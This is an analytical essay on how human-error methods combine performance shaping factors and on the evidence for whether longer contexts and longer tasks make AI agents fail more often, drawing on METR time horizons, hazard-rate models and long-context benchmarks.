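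A plausible explanation is that strong acceleration reduces the blood supply to the eyes. Pilots can still read a bright dial with somewhat worse vision, but reading a dim one takes all the vision they have. The NRC staff describe a similar pattern as a "gating" effect, in which a condition such as mental fatigue does little harm on simple tasks and more on complex ones. They also found that combined effects were well above the sum of the separate effects when two tasks competed for the same limited mental resource. If one task almost fills a person's working memory, adding a second that also needs it can lead to a very high error rate.

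Noise and lack of sleep combine in the opposite way. Broadbent (1963) reviewed experiments that had applied different stresses to comparable people doing similar tasks. Heat seemed to act independently of noise and sleeplessness, but noise and sleeplessness partly cancelled each other. A likely reason is that noise distracts a rested person but helps keep a tired one alert. If so, the multiplier for noise is above 1 for a rested person and below 1 for a tired one, and no single value is right for both. Results like this are rare, but the HEART interviewee mentioned the same pair as an example of one condition offsetting another.

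### Factors that overlap

A separate dispute is whether factors are independent. All but one of the specialists whom Baweja and colleagues interviewed thought that factors influence one another, although nearly all their methods treat the factors as independent. The CREAM interviewee gave the example of available time, saying that what matters is how much time people think they have. That could easily depend on their training and on what the display shows them.

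Overlap between factors can cause large errors through double counting. Suppose complex tasks produce four times as many errors as simple ones, entirely because they increase the operator's workload, and a heavy workload from any source has a multiplier of 4. An analyst who applies one multiplier for complexity and another for workload gets 16, when the right answer is 4. Adding the two increases of 3 to the baseline of 1 gives 7, which is still too high, so switching from multiplication to addition doesn't solve the problem. The analyst has to define the factors so that they don't overlap, or model how one leads to another. Laumann and Rasmussen recommend the first option for SPAR-H, with new factor descriptions that overlap less.

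*Performance Shaping Factor Dependency Assessment* (2024) takes the second approach. It looks in civil aviation accident reports for mediating effects, in which one factor acts through another, as complexity acts through workload in the example. *Impact of Correlation between Performance Shaping Factors on Their Multipliers* (Takao, Takeda and Kitada, 2022) examines how correlations between factors affect SPAR-H's multipliers. The question is still open, and *Analysis of Causal Relationships in Performance Shaping Factors* (Yao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) returns to it, combining correlations with DEMATEL, a technique for mapping how factors influence one another.

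Correlated factors may also be more harmful together. Katrina Groth's 2009 thesis, *A Data-Informed Model of Performance Shaping Factors*, notes that almost every set of factors contains some interdependence, yet few methods account for it. Groth used factor analysis, which finds groups of variables that tend to vary together, to identify "error contexts", specific combinations of factors that raise the probability of error more than the same factors acting alone.

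Error contexts are useful because an analyst can look for a few dangerous combinations of factors instead of applying one rule to everything. But factor analysis alone shows only which factors occur together. To show that a combination raises the error rate, a researcher also needs to know how often people faced it and made no mistake.

Groth's model uses Bayes' theorem in place of the usual linear calculation. Some newer methods similarly use Bayesian belief networks, which can hold a separate error probability for each combination of conditions. Such a network can represent gating, cancellation or a veto without a special rule, but it needs a lot of data, because eight factors that are each either good or bad have 256 combinations. The NARA interviewee suggested starting with experiments on three factors at a time, and Baweja and colleagues recommend the same. With two levels per factor,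 each experiment needs only eight sets of conditions.

### Effects that come late or persist

Timing is a further complication. A factor's effect may start some time after the factor does (a lag effect) or continue after the factor has gone (a linger effect). Stress, for instance, may build up over several minutes after an alarm and remain high after the crew has brought the plant under control.

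Two conditions can therefore combine even if they never occur at the same time. Suppose stress has a multiplier of 5, which is 4 above the normal value of 1, and this excess halves every ten minutes once the cause is gone. After twenty minutes the multiplier is still 2. An analyst who rates only the conditions at that moment would leave out the stress, and could attribute the extra errors to a condition that is present, such as a poor display. The standard formulas have no term for time, so whether they add or multiply, they can't distinguish a lingering effect from the effect of a current condition.

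### The case for multiplying anyway

Multiplication is simple, and the alternatives need data that analysts rarely have. The expert who described veto power saw no theoretical reason to prefer multiplying over adding if the factors are independent, but thought multiplication better suited to a field whose estimates span several orders of magnitude. Three conditions with multipliers of 10 raise an error probability by a factor of 1,000 if they multiply, and by a factor of 28 if their increases over the baseline are added. A method that adds would need some very large individual multipliers to take an operator from one error in a thousand to near-certain failure.

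Multiplying does provide the caution that the NARA interviewee valued, since the product for two adverse conditions is never smaller than the additive result. A regulator may reasonably prefer to overestimate the chance that an operator fails. But multiplying is cautious only compared with adding. Analysts who measured the effect of acceleration on bright dials would badly underestimate its effect on dim ones, even if they multiplied.

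Many of the interviewees shared the HEART specialist's view that finding the worst conditions matters more than exact probabilities. Many errors make little difference to a plant's overall risk, and risk models already have large uncertainties, so a rough figure may be enough to show which actions need attention. This is probably the best defence of multiplication, although the choice of rule can also change the ranking. Suppose two tasks have the same nominal error probability, but one has a single adverse condition with a multiplier of 20 and the other has three conditions with multipliers of 3 each. Multiplication gives the second task a combined multiplier of 27, which makes it the riskier one, while addition gives it only 7. A plant that could improve only one of the tasks would choose differently depending on the rule.

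## Does a longer context cause more errors?

A longer context usually causes more errors, but the effect ranges from none to near-total failure, depending on what the extra text contains and what the model has to do with it. When an agent's context grows from 5,000 tokens to 100,000, at least four things can change. The model has more tokens to process, and a fact it needs may be in a worse position, such as the middle. The context may also contain more distracting material that resembles the right answer, and more items to work through, such as 500 invoices instead of five.

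Many long-context tests change several of these together, so a lower score doesn't show which one caused it. The experiments below are attempts to separate them. Nearly all use a single long prompt, without the extra steps that usually come with a long context in an agent's work.

### More tokens

A longer context can cause errors even when the model can find the relevant passage, although such errors are usually attributed to a failure to find it. Du, Tian and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*. They split short problems into the information needed and the question, and put up to 30,000 tokens of filler between them. In a separate check, they asked the model to recite the problem word for word. With essays as filler, Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, perfectly recited 970 of 1,000 questions from the knowledge test MMLU,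 but its accuracy in answering them fell by 24.2%.

Essays might still distract a model, so Du and colleagues also used blank space as filler. In two small open models, they masked the filler so that the model could not attend to it. The usable text was then the same as in the short version, but with a larger gap in the middle. Llama's accuracy at adding three numbers from a list still fell from 97% to 47%, and its accuracy on coding problems fell from 57.3% to 7.3%.

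Masked filler has no content, so the likely cause is position. A model represents each token's position in the text, and its training covers some positions better than others. Du and colleagues link their result to earlier work that gives this explanation, but they did not test it directly. When they put the blank space before both the information and the question, accuracy still fell by up to 20% for Llama and 17% for Mistral 7B, the other small model, so the drop does not depend on a gap between the two.

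Accuracy mostly fell less in the larger models of the time. With 30,000 blank tokens, GPT-4o lost 7 percentage points on school mathematics, 1 on MMLU and none on adding numbers. Gemini 2.0 gained 6.2 points on the school mathematics. Claude lost 67.6 points on MMLU, but its published results for two unrelated tasks are identical, probably by mistake, so the Claude figures deserve little weight.

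Newer models write out their reasoning before they answer, and extra text in the prompt can shorten this reasoning. In *Reasoning Shift*, Rodionov, Garipov and Yakushev (2026) put 64,000 tokens of Shakespeare's plays in front of 400 olympiad-level mathematics problems and labelled the plays as old data.

| Model | Accuracy, problem alone | Accuracy with Shakespeare | Cut in reasoning length |
|---|---|---|---|
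| Qwen3.5-27B | 74.5% | 67.8% | 43% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 72.7% | 67.0% | 32% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 73.8% | 64.0% | 51% |
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview | 82.8% | 80.3% | 14% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 74.8% | 70.8% | 21% |

Rodionov and colleagues ran 30 of the problems 50 times each, with and without the plays, on Gemma and gpt-oss-120b. Adding the plays lowered accuracy mostly on the problems of medium and high difficulty.

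This makes sense if the model mainly cuts checking, which easy problems rarely need. On a simpler mathematics test, the added text shortened Qwen3-32B's reasoning by 12% before its first candidate answer and by 36% after it. Rodionov and colleagues then took nearly finished reasoning, removed the last 64 tokens and had the model write them again. The model ended its reasoning there 21% of the time with no extra text and 46% with 16,000 extra tokens. The reasoning up to that point was identical, so the extra text must have caused the difference. Qwen3-32B also gave its top confidence rating to 62% of partial solutions without the extra text and to 90% of the same solutions with it.

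Shorter reasoning doesn't always lead to errors. When an unrelated problem came earlier in the conversation, Gemini's reasoning on graduate-level science questions was 74% shorter, but its score fell by only 0.9 points. Shorter reasoning also doesn't explain all the errors. Rodionov and colleagues fine-tuned Olmo 3, a 7-billion-parameter model, to keep its reasoning at nearly full length, but 32,000 tokens of irrelevant text still lowered its accuracy from 96.1% to 93.8%.

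Removing the text works better than asking the model for more effort. Rodionov and colleagues took Gemma's finished reasoning and added an instruction to check everything again. Accuracy rose from 67.0% to 68.3% with Shakespeare's plays still in the context, and to 71.8% with the plays removed. A harness could do something similar by giving a hard subproblem to a model with an empty context.

### A fact in a bad position

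The best-known problem with long inputs was once the position of information within them. In *Lost in the Middle*, Nelson Liu and colleagues found that models of the time used a fact less reliably when it was in the middle of the input than at the beginning or end. The proposed explanation was that the models failed to retrieve the fact even though it was in the input.

By mid-2025, the position of information in the context had largely stopped affecting accuracy in simple searches. Chroma's *Context Rot* (2025) covers 18 models, including GPT-4.1, Claude 4 and Gemini 2.5. The basic test hides one sentence, the "needle", in a long stretch of essays or research papers and asks a question that the sentence answers. Chroma tried 11 positions for the needle and found no notable difference between them, but accuracy fell as the text got longer.

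Position still mattered when the model had to reproduce the whole input. Chroma asked models to copy a sequence that repeated one word up to 10,000 times, with one different word somewhere in it. Models placed the odd word correctly most often when it came near the start, especially in long sequences. This is plausibly because copying, unlike finding one sentence, requires the model to keep its place among thousands of identical words.

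### More distracting material

A distractor is text that is on the same subject as the answer but doesn't answer the question. In one of Chroma's tests, the model had to say what writing advice the user's college classmate had given. The correct answer was to write every week, and one distractor gave a college professor's advice to write every day. The proposed explanation is that the model confuses similar passages, so it finds relevant text but picks the wrong passage.

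To isolate the effect of distractors, Chroma kept the question and needle the same and added either one distractor or all four. One distractor lowered accuracy, and four lowered it further. Some distractors did much more harm than others, and the harm grew with the length of the surrounding text. An analyst therefore could not give each distractor a fixed effect, even for one model.

When they failed, Claude models tended to say that they could not find an answer, while GPT models more often gave a confident wrong one. Both count as failures on a test, but an agent that stops to ask which customer is due a refund does less damage than one that pays the wrong customer.

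Text not intended as a distractor can also affect performance. All 18 models did better when Chroma shuffled the sentences of the surrounding essays into random order. Chroma doesn't know why, but the result means fillers of the same length and subject can have different effects.

In a more realistic test, Chroma asked 306 questions about past conversations between a user and an assistant. Every model did better with only the relevant parts, about 300 tokens, than with the full history of about 113,000 tokens. The full history also contained distractors and required the model to find the right passage, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of length. Chroma sells search tools for AI applications, so it has a commercial interest in showing that models do badly with everything in the context, although it has published its code.

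### More items to process

Counting the positive reviews in a pile of 500 takes more work than finding one review in it. In *Understanding LLM Performance Degradation in Multi-Instance Processing*, Chen, Pilehvar and Camacho-Collados (2026) gave 16 models eight tasks of this kind, such as classifying reviews, identifying languages and adding up the answers to sums. They used only items that every model had got right when given that item alone. The number of items ranged from 2 to 2,000, and a run succeeded only if the final total was exactly right.

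Success declined slowly up to about 100 items and then fell sharply. No model succeeded in more than 40% of runs with 1,000 items or more, and at 2,000 items every model succeeded in fewer than 20%. Shuffling the items made little difference.

Adding items also adds text, so Chen and colleagues tested length separately by attaching a passage labelled as irrelevant to each item. This raised the average item from 136 tokens to 326, but success hardly changed. They also compared sets of naturally long and short items. With the number of items held fixed, the correlation between total length and success stayed near zero (−0.05 to 0.12).

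The padding test is good evidence that the number of items matters more than length in this kind of task, but it doesn't show that length is harmless. With two items, the padding adds only about 400 tokens, which is too little to test the effect of length. With 1,000 items, most runs fail anyway. The informative cases are in between, such as 100 items, where the padding takes the input from about 14,000 tokens to 33,000. Chen and colleagues also left the most expensive models out of the test.

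The proposed mechanism is that the model has to repeat an operation many times and then combine the results. Even if the model gets no worse at individual items, a very small error rate would make accuracy decline slowly and then collapse. If the model gets each item wrong independently with probability e, the chance of getting all n items right is (1 − e)ⁿ. When e is 0.1%, that chance is 90% for 100 items, 37% for 1,000 and 14% for 2,000.

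Assuming that errors are independent is too simple, though. When Chen and colleagues asked for an answer on every item, Grok 4 Fast's failed runs averaged 117 wrong items, while Gemini 2.5 Flash's averaged about six. Grok's errors seem to come in bursts, perhaps after it loses track of the list. In some runs, every item was right but the total was wrong. Models seldom warned of the problem. They left items out in 171 runs, but suggested splitting the list into batches in only 27 of those.

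*Reasoning Shift* makes the same comparison on a smaller scale. Rodionov and colleagues also gave models two olympiad problems in one prompt, which adds very little text. For four of the five models, this lowered accuracy more than adding 64,000 tokens of Shakespeare's plays did, and for gpt-oss-120b the two had the same effect. Gemini 3 Flash's accuracy fell from 82.8% to 67.0% with a second problem and to 80.3% with the plays.

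### Dividing the input

If long inputs cause errors, an obvious remedy is to divide them among several copies of a model and merge the results. Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Divide and Conquer Work for Long Context LLM?*, worked out when this should help. They split the loss into three parts: what any division of the task must lose, what the merging step loses, and what the workers lose through their own mistakes. If ρ is the share of the ideal score that remains after each part, then

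ρ(system) = ρ(task) × ρ(merging) × ρ(workers)

With shares of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.8, the system keeps about 65% of the ideal score. The equation multiplies the shares of the score that remain, not probabilities of failure, so it is closer to IDHEAS-ECA's probabilistic sum than to the multiplicative models of human error. It is not evidence for either, because it is true by definition. Each ratio's numerator cancels the next one's denominator, so the equation would hold for any data.

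Xu, Zhu and colleagues' argument could be wrong in its assumption about length. They assume that loss, defined as −log ρ, grows faster than linearly with length when a single model reads everything, but only linearly when a system reads fixed-size pieces. Linear growth means that every extra 10,000 tokens removes the same proportion of the remaining score. Under this assumption, the divided system must score higher beyond some length, even if its workers are weaker models.

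They judged that this fitted their results with GPT-4o and other models of that generation, on inputs of up to 128,000 tokens. Dividing the input helped with summaries, questions about long texts and finding, say, the second-smallest number in a list. It made little difference to looking up a single value. It failed when the model had to work out which character's name was missing from a script, because the clues were spread across the whole text. Smaller pieces sometimes did worse. On one set of questions, Llama 3.1 70B scored 0.63 with pieces of 16,000 tokens and 0.55 with pieces of 2,000.

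### How much of the effect remains in late 2026

The best current models have nearly eliminated errors on some long-context tests. In one of these, MRCR, the model must return the reply to one particular request in a long conversation that contains several similar ones, so the test combines the effects of position and distractors. According to OpenAI's September 2026 launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, the model scored 100% on the version with eight similar requests at 256,000 to 512,000 tokens, and 96.3% at 512,000 to a million. Its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 91.5% and 73.8%. Willison (2026), in *GPT-6 Astra*, suggested that OpenAI might have solved one of the lasting difficulties of long context, which seems right for this kind of search.

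Tests that require more work as the input grows still show a clear decline. In one GraphWalks task, the model receives a list of connections between points and has to trace paths outwards from one of them. According to Agentpedia's summary of Anthropic's technical report, Mythos 5 scored 91.1 out of 100 at 256,000 tokens and 79.4 at a million. Claude Opus 4.8 fell from 85.9 to 68.1. Longer inputs contain larger graphs, so length and the number of items rise together. But Mythos 5 scored 97.5 at a million tokens on another GraphWalks task, which only requires finding the points that lead directly to a given one, so length alone can't explain its much lower score on tracing paths.

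Scores are lower still on long medical records, where the model must combine information scattered over many documents. On Artificial Analysis' *MLCR-AA*, Claude Fable 5.2 has the highest pass rate, at 43.9%, and GPT-6 Astra reaches 41.7%. There is no matching score for short records, so some or most of these failures may come from the difficulty of the medical questions. Still, Astra's near-perfect score on MRCR is a poor predictor of how it would do on an insurance claim with hundreds of pages of records.

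### When more context helps

Leaving information out of the context can also cause errors. An agent that has never seen the refund policy can't apply it, and a harness that summarizes a long session may lose something important. OpenAI notes that such summaries can omit why an earlier fix failed. In its coding tool Codex, Astra can instead keep notes and search earlier parts of the session.

The same type of document can help on one task and hurt on another. In *When Context Hurts*, Vigraham (2026) had teams of five Claude Sonnet 4 agents design ten pieces of software, with or without material from a team that had already worked on the problem. Vigraham measured the share of known design tradeoffs that a team discussed. A transcript of the earlier team's discussion raised this share from 3% to 59% for a rate limiter, which restricts how often users can call a service, but lowered it from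 48% to 26% for a tool that manages software on Kubernetes.

Vigraham's explanation is that existing material draws a team towards particular ideas. This helps a team that would otherwise settle quickly on the standard design, and hurts one that would have explored more widely. Teams that scored higher without documents tended to benefit less from them (a correlation of −0.82), so Vigraham recommends a trial run without extra context to predict whether adding it will help.

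That correlation probably overstates how well the trial would work. The change is the score with a document minus the score without it, so a starting score that is low by chance also makes the improvement look larger. Six of the seven statistically significant gains were on the rate limiter task. No document significantly changed the score on the cache task, which had the highest starting score. The evidence of harm is stronger, since transcripts significantly lowered the score on five of the other nine tasks. However, discussing fewer tradeoffs does not necessarily mean failing, and Vigraham varied the content of the added text rather than its length.

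### What a single multiplier would average over

The experiments with irrelevant text come closest to isolating a multiplier for context length, because they add tokens and very little else. The table shows some of their results as multipliers, using the failure rate on the short version as the nominal error probability.

| Model and task | Irrelevant text added | Failure rate | Multiplier for probability | Multiplier for odds |
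|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, adding numbers | 30,000 masked tokens | 3.0% to 53.0% | 17.7 | 36.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, MMLU | 30,000 masked tokens | 37.2% to 58.3% | 1.6 | 2.4 |
| gpt-oss-120b, science questions | 64,000 tokens of Shakespeare | 21.7% to 42.4% | 2.0 | 2.7 |
| gpt-oss-120b, olympiad problems | 64,000 tokens of Shakespeare | 26.2% to 36.0% | 1.4 | 1.6 |
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview, science questions | 64,000 tokens of Shakespeare | 10.4% to 10.4% | 1.0 | 1.0 |
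| Gemini 2.0, school mathematics | 30,000 blank tokens | 16.8% to 10.6% | 0.6 | 0.6 |

Llama's two multipliers differ by a factor of 11 with the same filler, or by a factor of 15 if odds are used instead of probabilities. On MRCR, GPT-6 Astra made no errors in the shorter range but had an error rate of 3.7% in the longer range. No multiplier can produce that increase from a nominal probability of zero.

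In an agent's ordinary work, a single multiplier for context length would also have to average over different kinds of extra tokens. These might be old tool results that the model can ignore, records that closely resemble the right one, another 400 invoices to add up, or the policy document the agent needs to answer correctly. A company could still calculate an average from its own logs, and that average might predict next month's failures quite well if the work stayed the same. If the agent moved from looking up single invoices to adding up hundreds, the average would be wrong even if the contexts did not get longer.

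An analyst would learn more from separate counts of the items and the similar-looking records than from a token count. The analyst would still need to estimate any remaining effect of length for each model and type of task.

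## Why do agents fail more often on longer tasks?

A longer task gives an agent more chances to make a mistake that spoils the result. Suppose a task needs H steps, the agent gets each step right with probability r, and a single wrong step is enough to fail. If errors on different steps are independent, then

probability of success = r^H

An agent that gets 99% of its steps right completes 90% of ten-step tasks but only 37% of 100-step tasks. The same arithmetic applies to long lists of items, but a harness can split a list among several copies of a model. It can't split a task where each step depends on the previous one.

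The chance of success falls to 50% after ln(0.5)/ln(r) steps, which is 69 steps when r is 0.99 and 693 when it is 0.999. An agent that makes a tenth as many mistakes per step can therefore do tasks about ten times as long with the same chance of success.

Real agents only loosely meet the formula's assumptions. Some steps are harder than others, one mistake can lead to the next, and an agent sometimes notices a mistake and repairs it. Success rates usually fall as tasks get longer, but sometimes more slowly or more quickly than r^H predicts.

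### Task length in human time

The steps in a real task are hard to count because agents take different routes. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, instead measures a task's length by the time a skilled person would take, a method described in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. METR pays professionals to do tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and averages the times of those who succeed. Each agent then attempts each task six times. METR fits a curve to the results, and the agent's 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve predicts success half the time. Agents usually finish several times faster than people, so the horizon doesn't show how long an agent works.

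METR's curve is a logistic model:

log(odds of success) = α − β log₂(t)

Here t is the human time, and α and β are constants for each agent. Every doubling of the task length multiplies the odds of failure by the same number. Ord (2025) reports in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* that Claude 3.7 Sonnet's horizon was 59 minutes at 50% success and 15 minutes at 80%. The odds of failure were therefore 1 at 59 minutes and 0.25 at 15 minutes. Going from 15 to 59 minutes is about two doublings, so each doubling roughly doubled the odds of failure.

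Horizons have grown quickly since then. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives Claude Opus 4.6 a horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. The interval is wide because METR had few tasks that long, and models were already succeeding at most of its tasks. METR warned that these tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. In November 2026 it published an update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). The update added much longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), and found that models were weaker at tasks needing judgment than at coding.

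The human times are uncertain. METR could not get valid timings for 29% of the tasks in its earlier set and used an expert's estimate instead (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026, *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*). In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) calculated that a systematic error as large as the usual difference between people's times would raise or lower the horizons by a factor of 2.3.

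Horizons from METR's tasks may not carry over to ordinary work either. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that agents in an OpenAI study finished 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without help. Opus 4.6, an older model, reached about 50% success on much longer METR tasks, at 12 hours. METR's tasks are self-contained, with clear goals and automatic scoring, and METR has found that agents do worse on messier tasks. The type of work matters too. The agents in OpenAI's study succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed 75% of complex coding tasks involving inference software, which runs trained models.

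### A constant hazard

Ord proposed that an agent has the same hazard in every minute of human time. An agent with a 50% horizon of T₅₀ would then succeed at a task of length t with probability

S(t) = 0.5^(t/T₅₀)

This is r^H with task length measured in minutes instead of steps. It makes T₅₀ a half-life, because each additional T₅₀ minutes of work halves the probability of success. Doubling a task's length squares that probability, so an agent with a 50% chance of completing one day's work has a 25% chance of completing two days' work.

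The formula also predicts how short a task must be for an agent to complete it reliably. The 80% horizon should be 0.32 times the 50% horizon, fairly close to the 0.25 that METR measured for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The 99% horizon should be about one seventieth of the 50% horizon, so an agent with a 12-hour half-life would reach 99% only on tasks of about ten minutes or less.

Ord took the approximate fit as indirect evidence that agents fail more often on long tasks because these tasks consist of many subtasks, an agent has to complete all of them, and it is not very good at recovering from earlier mistakes. But METR's data record only whether each run succeeded, not when it went wrong. The curve compares short tasks with long ones, so it can't show directly how the hazard changes during a run.

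### A hazard that falls

By February 2026, Ord had changed his mind. Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, credits a reanalysis of METR's data by Gus Hamilton. Hamilton used the Weibull distribution, which adds a shape parameter k to the constant-hazard formula:

S(t) = 0.5^((t/T₅₀)^k)

The hazard is constant when k is 1, falls over time when k is below 1 and rises when k is above 1. Hamilton's estimates of k were below 1 for every model and between about 0.6 and 0.9 for the leading ones, compared with 0.37 for people. The table shows the effect of k when the 50% horizon is one hour.

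| Shape k | Six-minute task | One-hour task | Two-hour task | Eight-hour task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (constant hazard) | 93% | 50% | 25% | 0.4% |
| 0.7 (within the range for agents) | 87% | 50% | 32% | 5% |
| 0.37 (people) | 74% | 50% | 41% | 22% |

Of two agents with the same 50% horizon, the one with the lower k succeeds more often on tasks longer than that horizon and less often on shorter ones. An agent with a k of 0.7, for example, fails about twice as many six-minute tasks as one with a constant hazard. Better models had a lower hazard at every length, but their values of k were not noticeably different.

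Ord was persuaded because k was significantly below 1 for every model. He did not consider the better fit decisive, since an extra parameter always improves the fit. The Weibull and METR's logistic curve fit about equally well, with the logistic slightly ahead. METR's curve can also imply a falling hazard. If the odds of failure double each time task length doubles, as they roughly did for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an agent with a one-hour horizon succeeds at 33% of two-hour tasks, close to the Weibull figure of 32%.

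The two curves differ much more for very short tasks, where failures are rare. Ord notes that the 99% horizon is 20 times shorter under the Weibull curve than under the logistic one, and that the data can't show which is right. Anyone who needs an agent to be 99% reliable would have to test it on many short tasks rather than extrapolate from its 50% horizon.

Nguyen and Fithian's results raise a different problem for any formula based on human time. They reanalysed the results of 26 models on 228 METR tasks, fitting whatever curve between human time and difficulty best predicted success, as long as difficulty never decreased with time. Tasks of 30 minutes were hardly more difficult for the models than tasks of two minutes. But under a constant hazard, an agent that succeeds at 90% of two-minute tasks should succeed at only 21% of 30-minute tasks. Below two minutes and above 30, difficulty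 rose fairly steadily with the logarithm of human time.

### Easy and hard tasks in one average

The overall hazard can fall even if it is constant in every task. Suppose an agent fails at 1% of steps in half of its tasks and at 20% of steps in the other half. At the first step, the average hazard is 10.5%. After ten steps, the agent is still on course in 90% of the easy tasks (0.99^10) but only 11% of the hard ones (0.8^10). The average hazard among these surviving runs is

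(0.904 × 0.01 + 0.107 × 0.20) / (0.904 + 0.107) = 3.0%

The agent is no more careful than before, but it has already failed most of the hard tasks, so the ones that remain are mainly easy. Ord raised this possibility in a footnote to the 2025 paper, before the reanalysis.

METR's data contain a lot of this kind of variation. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 passed all six runs on about a third of the tasks, failed all six on another third and had mixed results on the rest. If each task had carried a 50% chance of success, GPT-5 would have passed all six runs on only one task in 64. METR's tasks should therefore produce a falling hazard whether or not agents become more reliable as they work.

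The same problem affects the comparison with people. In METR's original data, people succeeded at about half of tasks that took 1.5 hours. With a constant hazard, they would have succeeded at about 6% of 12-hour tasks, but they succeeded at more than 20%. Ord suggests that people may be better at correcting earlier mistakes, but also points out that the human curve averages people of different abilities. If weaker workers fail early and stronger ones rarely fail, the average curve flattens even if nobody corrects their mistakes.

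A company can still use a falling hazard for prediction. A run that has gone well for ten steps is probably an easy one and deserves more confidence than a run that has just begun. But the company can't conclude that making its tasks longer would lower the hazard. To test that, it would need to run the same task many times and record where the first mistake occurs.

### Counting steps instead of minutes

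The time a task takes people can be a poor guide to how much an agent has to do. In *Beyond pass@1*, Khanal, Tao and Zhou (2026) ran ten open models on 396 tasks from three domains. On average, the models succeeded at 76% of tasks that take people up to five minutes, 60% of those that take 5 to 30 minutes and about half of the longer ones. The next table shows the average share of each task that the models completed, with each part weighted by its importance.

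| Domain | Up to 5 minutes | 5–30 minutes | 30–120 minutes | Over 120 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software engineering | 0.90 | 0.59 | 0.57 | 0.44 |
| Web research | 0.80 | 0.72 | 0.59 | 0.63 |
| Document processing | 0.74 | 0.69 | 0.66 | 0.71 |

Task length hardly affected success at document processing, probably because long document tasks need few steps. A document task that takes a person 45 to 60 minutes may need only four to eight tool calls, because the person spends most of that time reading. A software task that takes a person equally long needs 15 to 25. The domain also affected models differently. On tasks longer than 30 minutes, Llama 3.3 70B succeeded at 68% of web research tasks and 12% of software engineering tasks, while GLM-4.5 Air succeeded at 50% and 77%.

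Khanal and colleagues' figures don't support their conclusion that success falls faster than independent errors would predict. Qwen3 30B succeeded at 75.8% of the shortest tasks but only 22.2% of tasks lasting 30 to 120 minutes. They predicted 33% for the longer tasks by treating them as four times as long. But a 30-minute task is at least six times as long as any task in the shortest group, so the prediction should be 19% or less. DeepSeek V3 succeeded at 84.8% of the longer tasks, compared with a prediction of at most 64%. Success therefore falls more slowly with human time than independent errors would predict (r^H), much as it does in METR's data.

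*How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (Mittal, 2026) counts steps directly. It tests nine models, most of them old by late 2026, such as GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3 Haiku. The models had to keep a ledger of account balances, track a variable as it changed, apply a series of edits to a short string, or follow a hidden chain in which each tool call revealed the next link. Mittal compared three curves for how success declines as tasks get longer. The r^H curve fitted best in 28 of the 36 combinations of model and task. In the other eight, success typically stayed near perfect up to a certain length and then dropped.

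The chain task is the most agent-like of the four, and it gives the formula less support. Qwen2.5-72B followed every chain of two or four links, 87% of those with eight and 13% of those with 16. Given the eight-link result, r^H predicts 76% success at 16 links. Qwen2.5-7B did better at 16 links (33%) than at four (7%), which no value of r can produce. Mittal writes that eight of the nine models started at or near perfect success, but the published results show seven.

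Mittal also tried to separate the effect of the number of steps from that of context length, using the three tasks without tool calls. In the normal version, each operation arrived in a new turn and the model saw the whole history. In a second version, the harness kept only a short recent history and a summary of the current state. A third version gave all the operations in one turn. Each doubling of the number of operations multiplied the odds of failure by about 1.6 in the normal version, 2.0 with the shortened history and 1.5 in the single turn.

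Shortening the context made the decline steeper, probably because the model lost earlier work that it still needed. This suggests that a long context wasn't the main problem, and that cutting an agent's history carelessly can make it less reliable. The result doesn't show that context length is harmless, because a history of at most 32 short operations is much shorter than the contexts in which length alone causes errors.

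Accuracy per step also fell within longer runs, from 0.58 in the first third to 0.44 in the last. Mittal interprets this as a rising hazard, but hazard is the rate of failure among runs that have not yet failed, and these averages include runs that have. If an agent records one wrong balance, later answers that depend on it will be wrong even if the agent does every later sum correctly.

The study's projections for real work are not reliable enough to use. From an average step reliability of 0.61, Mittal projects 42% success on eight-step tasks and 24% on 100-step tasks. But a step reliability of 0.61 gives only 2% success over eight steps (0.61^8 ≈ 0.02). No single step reliability gives both projections, since 42% at eight steps implies about 0.90 per step and 24% at 100 steps implies about 0.99. Mittal may have averaged separate curves for each model and task, in which case the slow decline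 would come from mixing easy and hard cases.

### Less attention to each part

In *ProgramDistill*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested current models on tasks closer to real work. They removed features from working web applications and asked agents to restore them. The agents could use an intact copy of each application but could not see its code. Some tasks had one missing feature, and others had up to eight that depended on one another, such as logging in, creating a board and adding a card to it. The third column below shows r^H for eight features, where r is each model's success rate on one feature.

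| Model | One feature | Eight features, predicted | Eight features, measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 100% | 100% | 64% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 96% | 72% | 32% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 92% | 51% | 32% |

All three did worse than predicted, although the samples are small, with 50 tasks for one feature and 25 for eight. If Astra's true success rate were 95% per feature, it would have about an 8% chance of passing all 50 single-feature tasks and would restore all eight features in 66% of the eight-feature tasks. Its lower success rate on eight features could therefore come entirely from having more chances to fail. That explanation is less plausible for Opus 5, whose measured rate is less than half the predicted rate.

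The agents' behaviour suggests that they also fail more often on longer tasks because they check each feature less. With one feature missing, the nine agents in the study looked at the intact copy in an average of 34.6 steps and at their own version in 27.7. With eight missing, those averages fell to 8.5 and 6.8 steps per feature, so the agents looked only about twice as much in total while restoring eight times as many features. Some of this drop is reasonable, because one visit to a page can show several features. But the agents also left more of the work undone, as the share of placeholder code still in the finished application rose from 11.1% to 24.6%.

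If an agent gives less attention to each part of a longer task, r falls as H rises instead of staying fixed, and success drops faster than a test on single features would predict. A person with eight jobs to finish before lunch might also give each one less attention, but the agent may do so for different reasons. It may have learned in training to finish after a certain amount of work, or it may be losing track of what remains.

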